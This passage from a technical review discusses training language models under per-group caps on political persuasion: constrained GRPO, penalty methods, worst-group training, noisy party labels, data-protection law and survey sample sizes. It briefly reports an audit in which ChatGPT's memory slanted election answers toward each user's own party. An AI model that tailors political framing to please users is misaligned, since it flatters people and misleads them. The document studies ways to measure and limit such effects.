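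One can add limits to GRPO by combining the reward and penalties into a single score and then normalizing it, or by normalizing each part before combining them. Girgis and colleagues show that the order matters. Suppose that, within a batch, the predicted shift in group A has a standard deviation of 4 points, the shift in group B has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined score has a standard deviation of 2.43. Dividing by 2.43 to normalize the score means that a change of one standard deviation in A's shift changes the score by 0.99, while the same change in B's shift changes it by 0.16.

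If A's multiplier now rises to 0.3, A's weight halves. The standard deviation of the combined score falls to 1.26, so A's shift still counts for 0.95, while B's now counts for 0.32. The penalty on A therefore barely reduces the push on A and doubles the push on B.

Dividing each shift by its own standard deviation first avoids this. A's shift then counts for 0.6 before the change and 0.3 after it, and B's stays at 0.4. Girgis and colleagues' Constrained GRPO works this way, but its weights must sum to one, so raising one multiplier still lowers the other weights.

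Separate normalization discards the fact that the replies differ four times as much in their effect on A as in their effect on B, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not preserve the original objective exactly. A designer could reduce this distortion by treating the total effect as one signal and normalizing it alongside the capped shifts. The user shares would then keep their proper proportions, and only the multipliers would change scale, which training can correct. The correction would be imperfect if the spread of replies varied between prompts, because the same multiplier applies to every prompt.

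Girgis and colleagues first compared combining the signals before normalizing them with normalizing each one separately. They used a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal, with a 1% limit each on stepping on lava and running its battery low. When they combined the signals first, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training, although the learned multipliers stayed small. This is because when every attempt in a batch earns the same reward, only the penalties vary, and dividing by their spread scales up even a tiny penalty. An attitude-change model with this problem would stay far below its caps and give up total effect unnecessarily. With separate normalization, the agent used the violations it was allowed, and results varied less between runs.

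The driving experiment used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The main reward covered progress along the route, comfort and similar goals. Three limits required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel in 99% of scenes. The table gives results for difficult real scenes, plus an overall score for synthetic scenes that test how well the car recovers from a bad position.

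| Method | Drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalized first | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Multipliers, combined first | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
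| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Constrained GRPO raised drivable-area compliance from 0.789 to 0.928, while progress fell from 0.836 to 0.796. With equal fixed weights, the car made more progress and left the road more often than before. PPO-Lagrangian is an older method that also adapts its multipliers but trains a second network to estimate future rewards. It had fewer collisions and a better score on the synthetic scenes, but it lost the most progress.

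None of these methods reached 99% on the drivable area or on collisions in the test scenes. A model could similarly meet its caps on the users it trained with and exceed them on others. Girgis and colleagues also tried a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation. That model ended with a lower overall score on real scenes than it had started with (0.612), probably because a reward of zero contains no information about how to improve. Giving no reward to any policy over its cap might cause the same problem.

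In the arithmetic experiment, the main reward was for short answers, and the limits covered correctness and two format rules. GDPO, the third method in the next table, normalizes each part first but has no adaptive limits.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct, Constrained GRPO | Correct, PPO-Lagrangian | Correct, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.712 | 0.604 | 0.629 |
| 3 billion | 0.802 | 0.642 | 0.770 |
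| 7 billion | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.768 |

When the largest model was trained with GDPO, its answers averaged 127 tokens (word pieces), about half the 257 under Constrained GRPO, but many more of them were wrong. Training with PPO-Lagrangian made answers slightly more accurate than Constrained GRPO did, but they averaged 328 tokens. The case for Constrained GRPO over PPO-Lagrangian is therefore clear for the small models, but for the large one it rests mostly on convenience.

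These results support using multipliers with several limits at once. But every limit concerned a yes-or-no event that a program could check in each attempt, for as many attempts at the same problem as the researchers wanted. A person cannot have eight versions of a conversation and start each with the same opinion. GRPO could therefore train on attitude change only through a reward model that predicts the shift for each reply.

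### Fixed penalties and predictive multipliers

Pandit and colleagues avoid adaptive multipliers because they may meet a limit only on average over training. They add that averaging a large model's parameters is not a practical fix, and that the multiplier updates need tuning and can make training unstable. Their method, CS-RLHF, instead applies a fixed penalty to any excess over the limit.

Pandit and colleagues prove that if the reward never exceeds R_max in absolute value, a penalty weight of at least R_max / ε keeps the best policy's violation below ε. On a 100-point attitude scale, this rule gives a weight of 100 for keeping a group within one point of its cap, although any weight above 0.3 was enough in the three-style example. In practice, they try several weights and choose a moderate one instead of using the rule, so some tuning is still needed.

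Human judges compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with an adaptive multiplier, on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, CS-RLHF won about 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. These figures cannot settle the dispute, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the model that scores harm. On a benchmark of 450 prompts that contain alarming words but are often harmless, the old scoring model correctly scored about 7% of Safe RLHF's responses, and the new one about 91%. The new scoring model could therefore account for most of the improvement.

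The old scoring model's failure does matter for caps, though, because a cap also depends on an accurate zero point. The model learned partly from comparisons, which rank one response as more harmful even when both are harmless. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can make the model score a safe response as unsafe.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a policy that serves a target population while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum level of welfare. This guarantee is similar to a floor on one group's shift. Adding a constant to the welfare of every response to a prompt doesn't affect comparisons between those responses, but it can change whether the policy meets the minimum. The designer must therefore either calibrate the welfare scale or require a minimum gain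 over the starting model, which cancels the constant.

A mean attitude shift has a natural zero because the researcher subtracts a control group's mean. A reward model that only learned which of two replies persuades group A more would not learn where that zero is. This would go unnoticed in GRPO, which cancels any constant error by subtracting the batch's average. But the multiplier's update compares the predicted shift with the cap, so the error is not cancelled there. If the reward model underestimates A's shift by two points, training until the predicted shift reaches a cap of five moves A by seven.

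Li and colleagues accept the criticism of averages but keep the adaptive multiplier, and base their updates on a prediction of the next gradient. Their optimistic rule replaces the current violation g_t, used in the ordinary rule, with the extrapolated value 2g_t − g_{t−1}.

If group A's shift was three points over its cap in the last round and is one point over now, the ordinary rule still raises the multiplier. The optimistic rule computes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and lowers it, because the violation is shrinking fast. In a toy problem with two responses and a 30% limit on one of them, optimistic updates made the final policy settle at the limit, while ordinary updates kept oscillating.

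Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model for helpfulness under one safety limit. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary version was less safe. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary updates unstable, and they judged the finished models with the same kind of scoring models that guided training. The experiment shows that the optimistic version's extrapolation helps when training would otherwise oscillate, but it doesn't show how often training oscillates with smaller steps.

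Neither team tested its method against the other's. Extrapolation amplifies measurement error in attitude change, a problem that does not show up when a model supplies the scores. If the measurements in two successive rounds have independent errors of equal size, the error in 2g_t − g_{t−1} is √5 (about 2.2) times as large. The fixed penalty avoids this amplification but still depends on measurement, because it applies only while the group appears to be over its cap.

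### Early worst-group training

The two methods from 2024 showed that averaging can fail a minority badly, and that training for the worst-off group can help.

For MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained the small language model GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were easy to reconcile because a review can be both cheerful and brief, much as style 2 moves both groups in the running example. The experiment doesn't show whether a given political topic has a reply that moves both parties equally well.

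The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The method does not require group labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated users correctly.

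On one of three datasets, the max-min model beat the untrained model in 57.8% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 55.6% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward with the 10:1 mix won 56.0% and 45.0%. Each figure comes from about 50 prompts, so a gap of ten points is only about one standard error. The minority did better under max-min in all three datasets, by 10 to 15 points, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

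Ramesh and colleagues' method, group robust preference optimization, is also abbreviated GRPO, but it does not use batches of replies. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to pick the most common survey answer in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China or Japan. The prompt named the country, and each country had between 309 and 712 questions. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the loss and raised accuracy in the worst-performing country, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. It gave most of the weight to the two countries where the model started out weakest.

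The model could see the country's name, so it could give a different answer for each country. The benefit came from training more heavily on the countries it was learning badly, and Ramesh and colleagues expect little gain when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

One simulation compared adaptive group weights with the simpler remedy of giving small groups more weight. When two groups were the same size but differed in difficulty, the simpler remedy changed nothing, while the adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss. Similarly, a chatbot can move two parties of equal size by different amounts, and weighting them by size would not help there either.

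In both projects, success meant matching what people already preferred or believed. Some later robust training is not designed around groups of people at all. For example, the method that Sahu and Wells (2026) describe in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* guards against changes in preferences after training and does not protect any named group.

### Overlapping groups and a coffee tasting

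Political groups overlap because one user can be a Republican, under 30 and a parent. Training a separate policy for every combination of six such traits would require up to 64 policies, most with little data. Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, handles overlapping groups without splitting the data.

The method chooses among a fixed list of responses. For each group, it keeps a "specialist", a set of probabilities for those responses, and gives that specialist a weight. A user receives the weighted average of the specialists for all the user's groups. The user then says which of two responses is better, and this one answer updates all of those specialists. A specialist gains weight when it would have done better than the current average. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

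Brodkey and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for all the groups at once. Take any fixed mixture of responses and ask how often a group's members would prefer it to the learned policy, minus how often they would prefer the learned policy. With high probability, this margin is at most

ε_k = 8 √(R H / n_k) + 8 R H / n_k.

Here n_k is the expected number of sampled users in group k. When the current policy helps choose which pair to compare, R is the number of responses minus one. H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with the distance the policy may move from its starting mixture. Doubling the number of groups therefore increases the error only slightly. Halving the error for a group takes about four times as many people from that group.

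The constants in the error bound are large. For a coffee test with about 3,000 training respondents, four coffees and six groups, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.85 for the whole population, and the largest possible margin is 1. For a group with a tenth of the respondents, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative. Reducing that group's bound to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 respondents from the group. The formula describes how the error scales, but only experiments can show how well the method works with a realistic sample.

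A second guarantee concerns welfare, the average value that members place on the responses they get. Brodkey and colleagues measure it by distortion, which is the welfare of the best fixed mixture for a group divided by the welfare under the learned policy. A distortion of 1 means the policy does as well as that mixture. Comparisons reveal which response someone prefers but only weakly by how much, so even unlimited data may leave some distortion. The limit is

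(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where a higher β means that choices follow preferences more reliably. At β = 1 the limit is 1.08. At β = 4 it is 2.07, which would leave a group with slightly less than half of the welfare it could have had. No method can promise more from one comparison per person when group membership says nothing about taste. If a group's members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose, the limit falls to 1.

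The coffee test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. One of the six groups included everyone, and the other five were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Brodkey and colleagues turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, trained on nine-tenths of the respondents and measured welfare on the rest. They repeated this many times with different splits.

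The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which finds the one mixture that no other mixture beats across the whole population. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.15 to 0.25. These distortions mean that the worst-off group received about 93% of the welfare of its best mixture under GLHF and about 78% under Nash learning.

Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave a distortion of 1.12. Training one policy for everybody had therefore left the worst group further behind than no training, even though it raised average welfare. GLHF's advantage over no training was also small in this test. It was much larger in a test where a language model rated six answers to why the sky is blue, two of them wrong. There GLHF's distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the equal mixture.

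GLHF's advantage shrank as the simulated comparisons became noisier. With comparisons that followed the coffee ratings only loosely, and with pairs drawn at random, GLHF still beat the methods that trained one policy for everyone, but at the two noisiest settings it did slightly worse than the equal mixture. Attitude ratings are noisy too, so a group-specific policy trained on them might need many more people before it improved on the starting model.

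Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to a reward that differs between overlapping groups of real people. But the respondents had rated all four coffees, so Brodkey and colleagues could look up each person's rating of the coffees the policy had not served. This is impossible with persuasive conversations. A designer who applied the method to attitude shifts would also have to add the caps.

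### A reward measured on people

Training on people's measured attitudes under per-group caps remains untried, and several features of that task have no counterpart in the tests above.

One difficulty is the cost of measuring attitude shifts. Even the agent in the small grid needed 512,000 attempts, about nine times the number of conversations Hackenburg and colleagues used to build their persuasion reward model. Each of those conversations took a paid participant several minutes. Most of the training would therefore have to use predicted shifts, with occasional checks on people. The caps would then hold for the predicted shifts, and the prediction errors could differ by party.

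The experiments with multipliers also had no measurement delay, so each update could use the current policy's results. A designer who cares about attitudes a month later has to base each update on the effects of policies that training has since replaced.

Suppose that, in the running example, only group A has a cap, of five points, and there is no KL penalty. Without delay, the multiplier cycled, and one policy in four moved A by eight points. If each update instead uses the shift from four rounds earlier, the multiplier overshoots in both directions and the cycle lengthens to 19 rounds. The policy moves A by eight points in ten of those rounds, by four in two, and by one in seven. The average is still exactly five, but a model released at a random point in the cycle would exceed the cap more than half the time. Smaller steps or a KL penalty would dampen the swings, but nobody has tested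 how much of either is needed when the delay lasts weeks.

The tests also used tasks that stayed fixed. Roads and sums do not change in response to a model's behavior, but a party's supporters may come to distrust a chatbot. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about political bias reduced persuasion by 28%. If persuasion fell this way for one party during training while its cap was binding, its mean shift would drop below the cap and its multiplier would fall, so training would make the model push harder to persuade the people who had just begun to distrust it.

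## Which group labels the methods need, and what wrong labels do

Caps, floors and max-min objectives are all defined in terms of groups, so a developer needs to know who belongs to which group. Labels can be needed at three stages. To measure each group's shift, the developer has to sort survey participants, including the controls, by their politics. Training under caps requires predicting how far each reply moves each group, and a reward model can learn to do this only from participants with known labels. After deployment, a group-aware policy also needs a label for every user, because it gives different groups different replies.

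A common policy doesn't need users' group labels once deployed. After the reward models are trained, they predict one shift for A and another for B for each candidate reply, regardless of who sent the message. The only other input is each group's share of users. A company could therefore cap shifts by party while knowing the politics of only a few thousand paid participants, plus fresh samples to check the released model. To get the larger total effect of a group-aware policy, it would have to label every user. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction for classifiers, which in their set-up may use a sensitive trait in training but not afterwards. They describe this as a common legal restriction.

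### Party, inferred party or starting attitude

Asking people which party they support is the most direct way to get a label. The question has to come before the conversation, since a persuasive chatbot might change the answer. Some labels will still be wrong. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that social pressure can distort how people report their political affiliation, and that records go out of date.

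People who support neither party need their own group. Suppose two parties each have the support of 40% of users, and the other 20% are independents. A style of reply moves partisans by an average of 3 points and independents by 9. If a two-way label splits the independents evenly, each labelled group moves by an average of (40 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 50 = 4.2 points. Both labelled groups satisfy a five-point cap, although the independents have moved almost twice that far.

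A model can also infer party from what people write. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether forum users were Republicans or Democrats. They scored its guesses with macro F1, which counts both missed and false labels for each party; random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect labels give 1. On Debate.org, where 3,511 users had stated their party, GPT-4o scored 0.75 from political posts and 0.69 from posts on other subjects. Posts about religion were more revealing than posts about sport or music.

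On Reddit the scores were higher, at 0.83 and 0.80. But Lee and colleagues selected Reddit users whose comments were popular in a strongly partisan forum, so probably few were moderates. A score of 0.8 corresponds to roughly one wrong label in five. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better. Neither dataset tests how a model should label independents.

A designer can avoid party labels by grouping people by their starting attitude, with separate caps for opponents, supporters and the undecided. This works in any country and includes independents. It can also narrow the gap between the parties' average shifts. In the earlier example, opponents of the policy moved 15 points and everyone else moved 5, so the party with more opponents moved 12 points and the other moved 7. The parties' shares of opponents differed by 50 percentage points, so capping the opponents' shift at 8 points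 narrows the gap from 5 points to 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5 points.

That calculation assumes party has no effect of its own. If one party's supporters came to distrust the chatbot, the two parties' attitudes would diverge again, and a designer who recorded only starting attitudes would miss it. Starting-attitude labels also change with the issue, so a chatbot that discusses hundreds of issues needs hundreds of sets of labels.

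Labeling errors compound when groups overlap. If the inferred party and age group are each wrong for 20% of people, independently, only 64% of people have both labels right. Wang and colleagues add that a rule can hold for every group and still fail where two groups intersect.

Mislabelling affects small parties most. If a party has 5% of users, and a classifier recognizes 80% of its supporters but also assigns 5% of everyone else to it, then of every 10,000 users, the group labelled as supporters contains 400 real supporters and 475 other people. If real supporters move 10 points on average and the others move 3, the labelled group moves only 6.2. With eight parties, there are also 56 ways to mistake one party's supporter for another's, and a designer who wants to correct for these errors has to estimate how common each is.

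### When one label in five is wrong

In the running example, style 1 moves group A (60% of users) by 8 points and group B (40%) by 1. Suppose the labels are wrong for 20% of each group. Out of 100 users:

| Label | Truly A | Truly B | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 8 | (48 × 8 + 8 × 1) / 56 = 7.0 |
| B | 12 | 32 | (12 × 8 + 32 × 1) / 44 = 2.9 |

A 7-point cap on A looks satisfied even though A has moved 8 points, and a 7-point gap looks like 4.1 points. The average over all users is still 5.2 points, so checking it would not reveal the problem. With 30% of labels wrong, about the error rate for non-political posts on Debate.org, the gap would look like 2.7 points.

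Lamy and colleagues show that for two groups, wrong labels shrink the gap by a fixed factor:

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap.

Here α is the share of people labelled A who belong to B, and β is the share of people labelled B who belong to A. These differ from the 20% error rate within each true group. In the table, α is 8/56 = 0.14 and β is 12/44 = 0.27, so the factor is 0.58. To hold the true gap to one point, the designer caps the measured gap at 0.58 points.

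The same assumptions give a correction for caps. If m_A and m_B are the measured shifts, then

Δ_A = ((1 − β) m_A − α m_B) / (1 − α − β),

which recovers the true 8 points. A small sample of people with both a reliable and an unreliable label is enough to estimate α and β. But dividing by 0.58 also multiplies the random error in the measured gap by 1.7, so the designer needs about three times as many participants for the same precision.

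The correction assumes that mislabelled people move as far as the rest of their group. This is doubtful, because weak partisans are probably both the easiest to mislabel and the most likely to react differently. Suppose the mislabelled members of A move 4 points and the others move 9, so the group still averages 8. The measured gap is then 6.0 points and the corrected gap is 10.3. The true gap is 7, so the correction makes the estimate less accurate.

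Training on uncorrected labels does less harm to a common policy than to a group-aware one. With caps of five points, the common policy uses style 1 in a third of conversations instead of a quarter, and group A shifts by 5.3 points. A group-aware policy sends a fifth of each group the replies meant for the other. If it meets the cap for people labelled A by mixing styles 1 and 2, it can use style 3 for everyone labelled B, whose measured shift is 4.6 points, but the true shift in group B is 5.4. Without caps, the same label errors remove about 60% of the increase in total effect that the group-aware policy gained by knowing the groups.

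### Guarantees when labels are unreliable

Wang and colleagues bounded how far a constraint can be violated in the true groups when it holds in the labelled ones. Let γ_g be the total variation distance between the true group g and the people labelled g, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people who have any given set of characteristics. If the constrained quantity differs by at most R between any two people, the violation in the true group is at most γ_g R. They state the result for R = 1, which suits error rates.

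In the example, one in seven people labelled A belongs to B, so γ_A is at most 1/7. Style 1's shifts range from 1 to 8 points, so R is 7 and the bound is 1 point, which equals the error in the table. Designers rarely know the range this precisely. On a 100-point scale, a person could in principle move 100 points in either direction, so R would be 200 and the bound would be 29 points, which is too loose to be useful for a cap of five.

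The distance γ_g is also hard to observe. Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most the share of group g with wrong labels, provided the errors leave the group's size unchanged. Here the errors change the group sizes, because 12 members of A are labeled B and only 8 members of B are labeled A. The distance for B can therefore reach 27%, even though only 20% of its members are mislabeled.

They propose two ways to guarantee the rule in the true groups:

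- **Distributionally robust optimization** requires the rule to hold for every possible group within distance γ_g of the labelled one. An imaginary opponent picks the least favourable membership, much as the opponent in group DRO picks the least favourable weights.
- **Soft assignment** gives each person a probability of belonging to each true group. It uses a second dataset with both kinds of label to learn how often each error occurs, and then requires the rule to hold for every assignment consistent with those rates.

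Soft assignment is the less cautious method because it uses more information. Applied to the table, it would give an upper bound on group A's shift, assuming that no subgroup moved backwards. People labelled A moved 7 points on average. If the one in seven who belong to B did not move at all, the rest moved 8.2 points. By the same reasoning, the members of A labelled B moved at most 10.7 points. Since 80% of A has the right label, A as a whole moved at most 8.7 points. The correction in the previous section gave exactly 8 only because it assumed that mislabelled people behave like the rest of their group.

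Wang and colleagues tested both methods by predicting high incomes in US census records and defaults among Taiwanese credit-card clients. They changed between 10% and 50% of the group labels at random. Training that ignored the label errors broke the rule by more as the labels got worse, while both robust methods satisfied it on average at every level of label error. The robust methods' predictions were less accurate, and the robust optimization method generally lost the most accuracy. With correct labels, the rule had only raised the share of wrong predictions on the census data from 14.5% to 14.6%, so nearly all the loss came from not knowing who was in which group. A chatbot trained this way would have a smaller total effect because it would stay well below caps it was already meeting.

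The version of the soft-assignment method with a proven guarantee returns a random mixture of models and relies on a solver that can find the best model at each step. The practical version does neither, so it loses the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues describe a follow-up by Narasimhan and others that enforces the rule on many possible sets of true labels at once. A later paper, *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020), adjusts the constraints themselves and can handle more than two groups and wrong labels in the data a model is used on after training. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) extends the bound and the robust optimization to AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people.

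In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) independently compared 14 classifiers on four datasets, flipping 10% to 90% of the labels for sex. Both of Wang and colleagues' methods had poor accuracy, while two simpler methods that treat the labels as correct did consistently well. However, classifiers with no fairness rule were already roughly fair on two of the datasets, so good results there are weak evidence that a method can handle wrong labels. The comparison also used only two groups, which is the easiest case for simple methods.

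### How much chatbots pick up about users' politics

A policy can become partly group-aware without anyone supplying labels. ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's earlier conversations, and Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested whether this affects political answers. Just before the US midterm elections, 160 users in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Without being given the memory setting, two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

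With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. An answer with memory and one without also differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The effect came mainly from what the answers emphasized. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. Individual shifts could be much larger than average. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it.

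These figures are preliminary, and they describe the slant of the text, not its effect on readers. For caps, they imply that a model tested without memory may produce different group shifts once users turn memory on. Even with memory off, the model can often see a user's full name and approximate location, which are clues to the user's group.

Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without a user request. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that users may not realize that such details shape the answers they get.

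A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, also contain information about an author's party. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) fed Llama 3.1 8B 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and looked for a direction in the activations that separates the parties. At one middle layer, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right for 64.4% of tweets. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that a model's answer understates how much partisan information it has processed.

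Politicians tweet partly to advertise their party, so the result is weak evidence about someone asking for help with a tax form. Tam's interventions also changed how the model completed political sentences, which is different from changing how it treats a Democrat or a Republican. Even so, deleting the partisan direction may not be enough to turn a group-aware model into a common one, because when Tam deleted it, some completions still leaned clearly to one side.

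### Political opinions in data-protection law

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for a stated purpose, or scientific research under safeguards where EU or national law provides for it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition extends to data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, so inferring someone's party is unlikely to avoid it. A recorded starting attitude towards a tax or a candidate is itself a political opinion. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, count such restrictions among the main reasons fairness methods often have to work without group data.

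The rule is most restrictive when a deployed policy uses the labels. Paid study participants can give explicit consent, which is enough to measure shifts and train a common policy. A group-aware policy would need a valid basis for processing data about the political views of every user it labels, and users who refused would form an unlabeled group.

Deliberate label errors can protect the privacy of participants who do consent. Lamy and colleagues show that flipping each label at random with a known probability satisfies differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a record reveals about a person. If the probability is 20%, someone in A is four times as likely to be recorded as A as someone in B is. This produces the kind of mislabelling shown in the table, but the designer knows the error rates, and the errors are unrelated to how far anyone moved. The correction for α and β therefore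 works as intended, though it still requires the larger sample.

### Doing without labels

Some methods try to protect groups that nobody has identified. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) describes an early version of robust training that gives more weight to cases with large errors, on the reasoning that they are more likely to come from a disadvantaged group. The designer specifies only how small a group might be. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) instead trains a second model to find regions of the data where errors are common, and gives those regions more weight.

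The early approach works badly for caps. Without labels, a cap on every group with at least 40% of users becomes a cap on the 40% who moved most. Suppose the chatbot moves nobody, but people's answers before and after differ at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, the 40% with the largest increases will show an average rise of almost 10 points, making a five-point cap impossible to meet. A max-min objective has the opposite problem, because the people who seem to have moved least include those who answered carelessly. Wang, Yin and colleagues similarly warn in their survey that a classifier's supposedly worst-off group may consist mostly of misclassified cases, and that focusing on them can make the model very sensitive to outliers.

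ARL avoids part of this by looking for patterns instead of individuals. On three of their four datasets, Ghosh and colleagues found it about as fair as methods that used the labels. Applied to a chatbot, it could search for kinds of user or conversation with unusually large shifts, but nothing directs it to the two parties in particular. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proves that the loss from using its discovered groups instead of the real ones is bounded by how far the two sets differ, but measuring that difference requires real labels. Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that anyone using ARL still needs some good group data to test the model and to monitor it after release.

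Political Consistency Training, the method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, needs no user labels because it evaluates only the model's text. Its benchmark pairs topics from opposite sides of US politics, such as socialism and capitalism, and gives the model the same request about each. One judge model compares the framing of the two answers, and another rates how helpful each answer is. Both measures are needed because a model could score well on balance by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by adopting whatever slant the request invites.

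With about 1,000 training prompts, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score for balanced framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores were higher than those of every leading commercial model in the comparison. On a separate test of whether a model helps both sides equally, the score rose from 82% to 98%. The training and evaluation judges came from different companies, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to match one judge's preferences.

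Unbalanced reference points still skew the target. During training, the judge places each answer between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example that the judge model generated beforehand. If one example is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts toward it. According to the paper, the method should carry over to multi-party systems, but its pairs come from US and Western politics, and eight parties would require balancing 28 pairings. The training also uses single requests without user history, so it would not catch the slant that memory adds in the ChatGPT audit.

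Balanced text also does not guarantee balanced effects, because party groups that start with different attitudes can react differently to the same reply. A developer who never asks readers about their politics cannot detect this.

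## Small samples and the stability of caps

Even with correct labels, a developer never sees a group's true mean shift, only an estimate based on the people surveyed. If individual attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a group supplies n people to talk with the chatbot and n more as controls, the estimate has a standard error of

20 × √(2 / n).

With 100 people per arm this is 2.8 points, more than half of a five-point cap.

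The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption. In one experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, warmth ratings had standard deviations between 18.5 and 22.3 points, but those describe ratings at one moment, and changes within a person probably vary less. In the team's study without a control group, a rise of 4.3 points equalled 0.37 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 12 points if they divided by the spread of the changes. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so using 12 instead of 20 would cut the sample sizes below to about a third.

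### How many people a cap takes

Suppose a group truly moves 4 points and its cap is 5. For a one-sided 5% test to show that the group is under its cap 80% of the time, each arm needs

2 × 20² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (5 − 4)² ≈ 4,950 people.

Checking two parties once would take nearly 20,000 people. For a party with 5% of the population, a developer who recruited at random would have to screen about 198,000 people to find enough supporters. The required sample size depends most on how far the shift is from the cap. With a cap of eight points, about 310 people per arm would be enough. Limits on the gap between two groups' shifts are harder to check, because the gap's standard error is 1.4 times that of either shift.

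Detecting small effects takes even more people. For a shift of 0.034 standard deviations, the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, a plain comparison would require about 13,600 people per arm (two-sided 5% test, 80% power). Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people and a standard error of 0.018, less than half of what a plain comparison would give, presumably because they adjusted for earlier answers. With the same precision per person, about 5,600 people in total would be enough.

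Another way to reduce surveying is to reuse one large control group, since the controls never talk to the persuasive chatbot. With 100 people in the chatbot arm, the standard error falls from 2.8 towards 2.0 as the control group grows. But a control group that is unrepresentative by chance would distort every later estimate in the same direction, and attitudes can change for other reasons during a long training run, making the control data outdated.

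### Why noise keeps multipliers above zero

A group's multiplier cannot fall below zero. When it is at zero, an estimated shift Δ̂_g that is too high can raise it, but one that is too low cannot lower it. The errors don't cancel, so the multiplier stays positive on average even when the true shift is below the cap.

For a fixed policy, let s be the slack (how far the group is below its cap), σ the standard error and η the step size. When σ is much larger than s, the multiplier's long-run average is roughly

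η σ² / (2s).

The same recursion describes waiting times in a busy queue, which also cannot fall below zero.

The effect is worst for small groups. If a developer surveys 1,000 people per arm at random, about 50 of them will belong to a party with 5% of users, and σ for that party is 4. With a true shift of 4, a cap of 5 and a step size of 0.01, the formula gives an average multiplier of 0.08. The exact value is closer to 0.06, because σ is only four times s. Under a group-aware policy, a multiplier equal to a group's share of users, here 0.05, is enough to cancel the training push on that group. Noise alone would therefore cancel the push on this party, even though its cap doesn't bind. For a party with 40% of users, noise in the same survey would weaken the push by about 1%.

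In practice, the policy would respond by shifting the small party's attitudes less. That would increase the slack and lower the multiplier, so training would settle with the party's mean shift below its cap.

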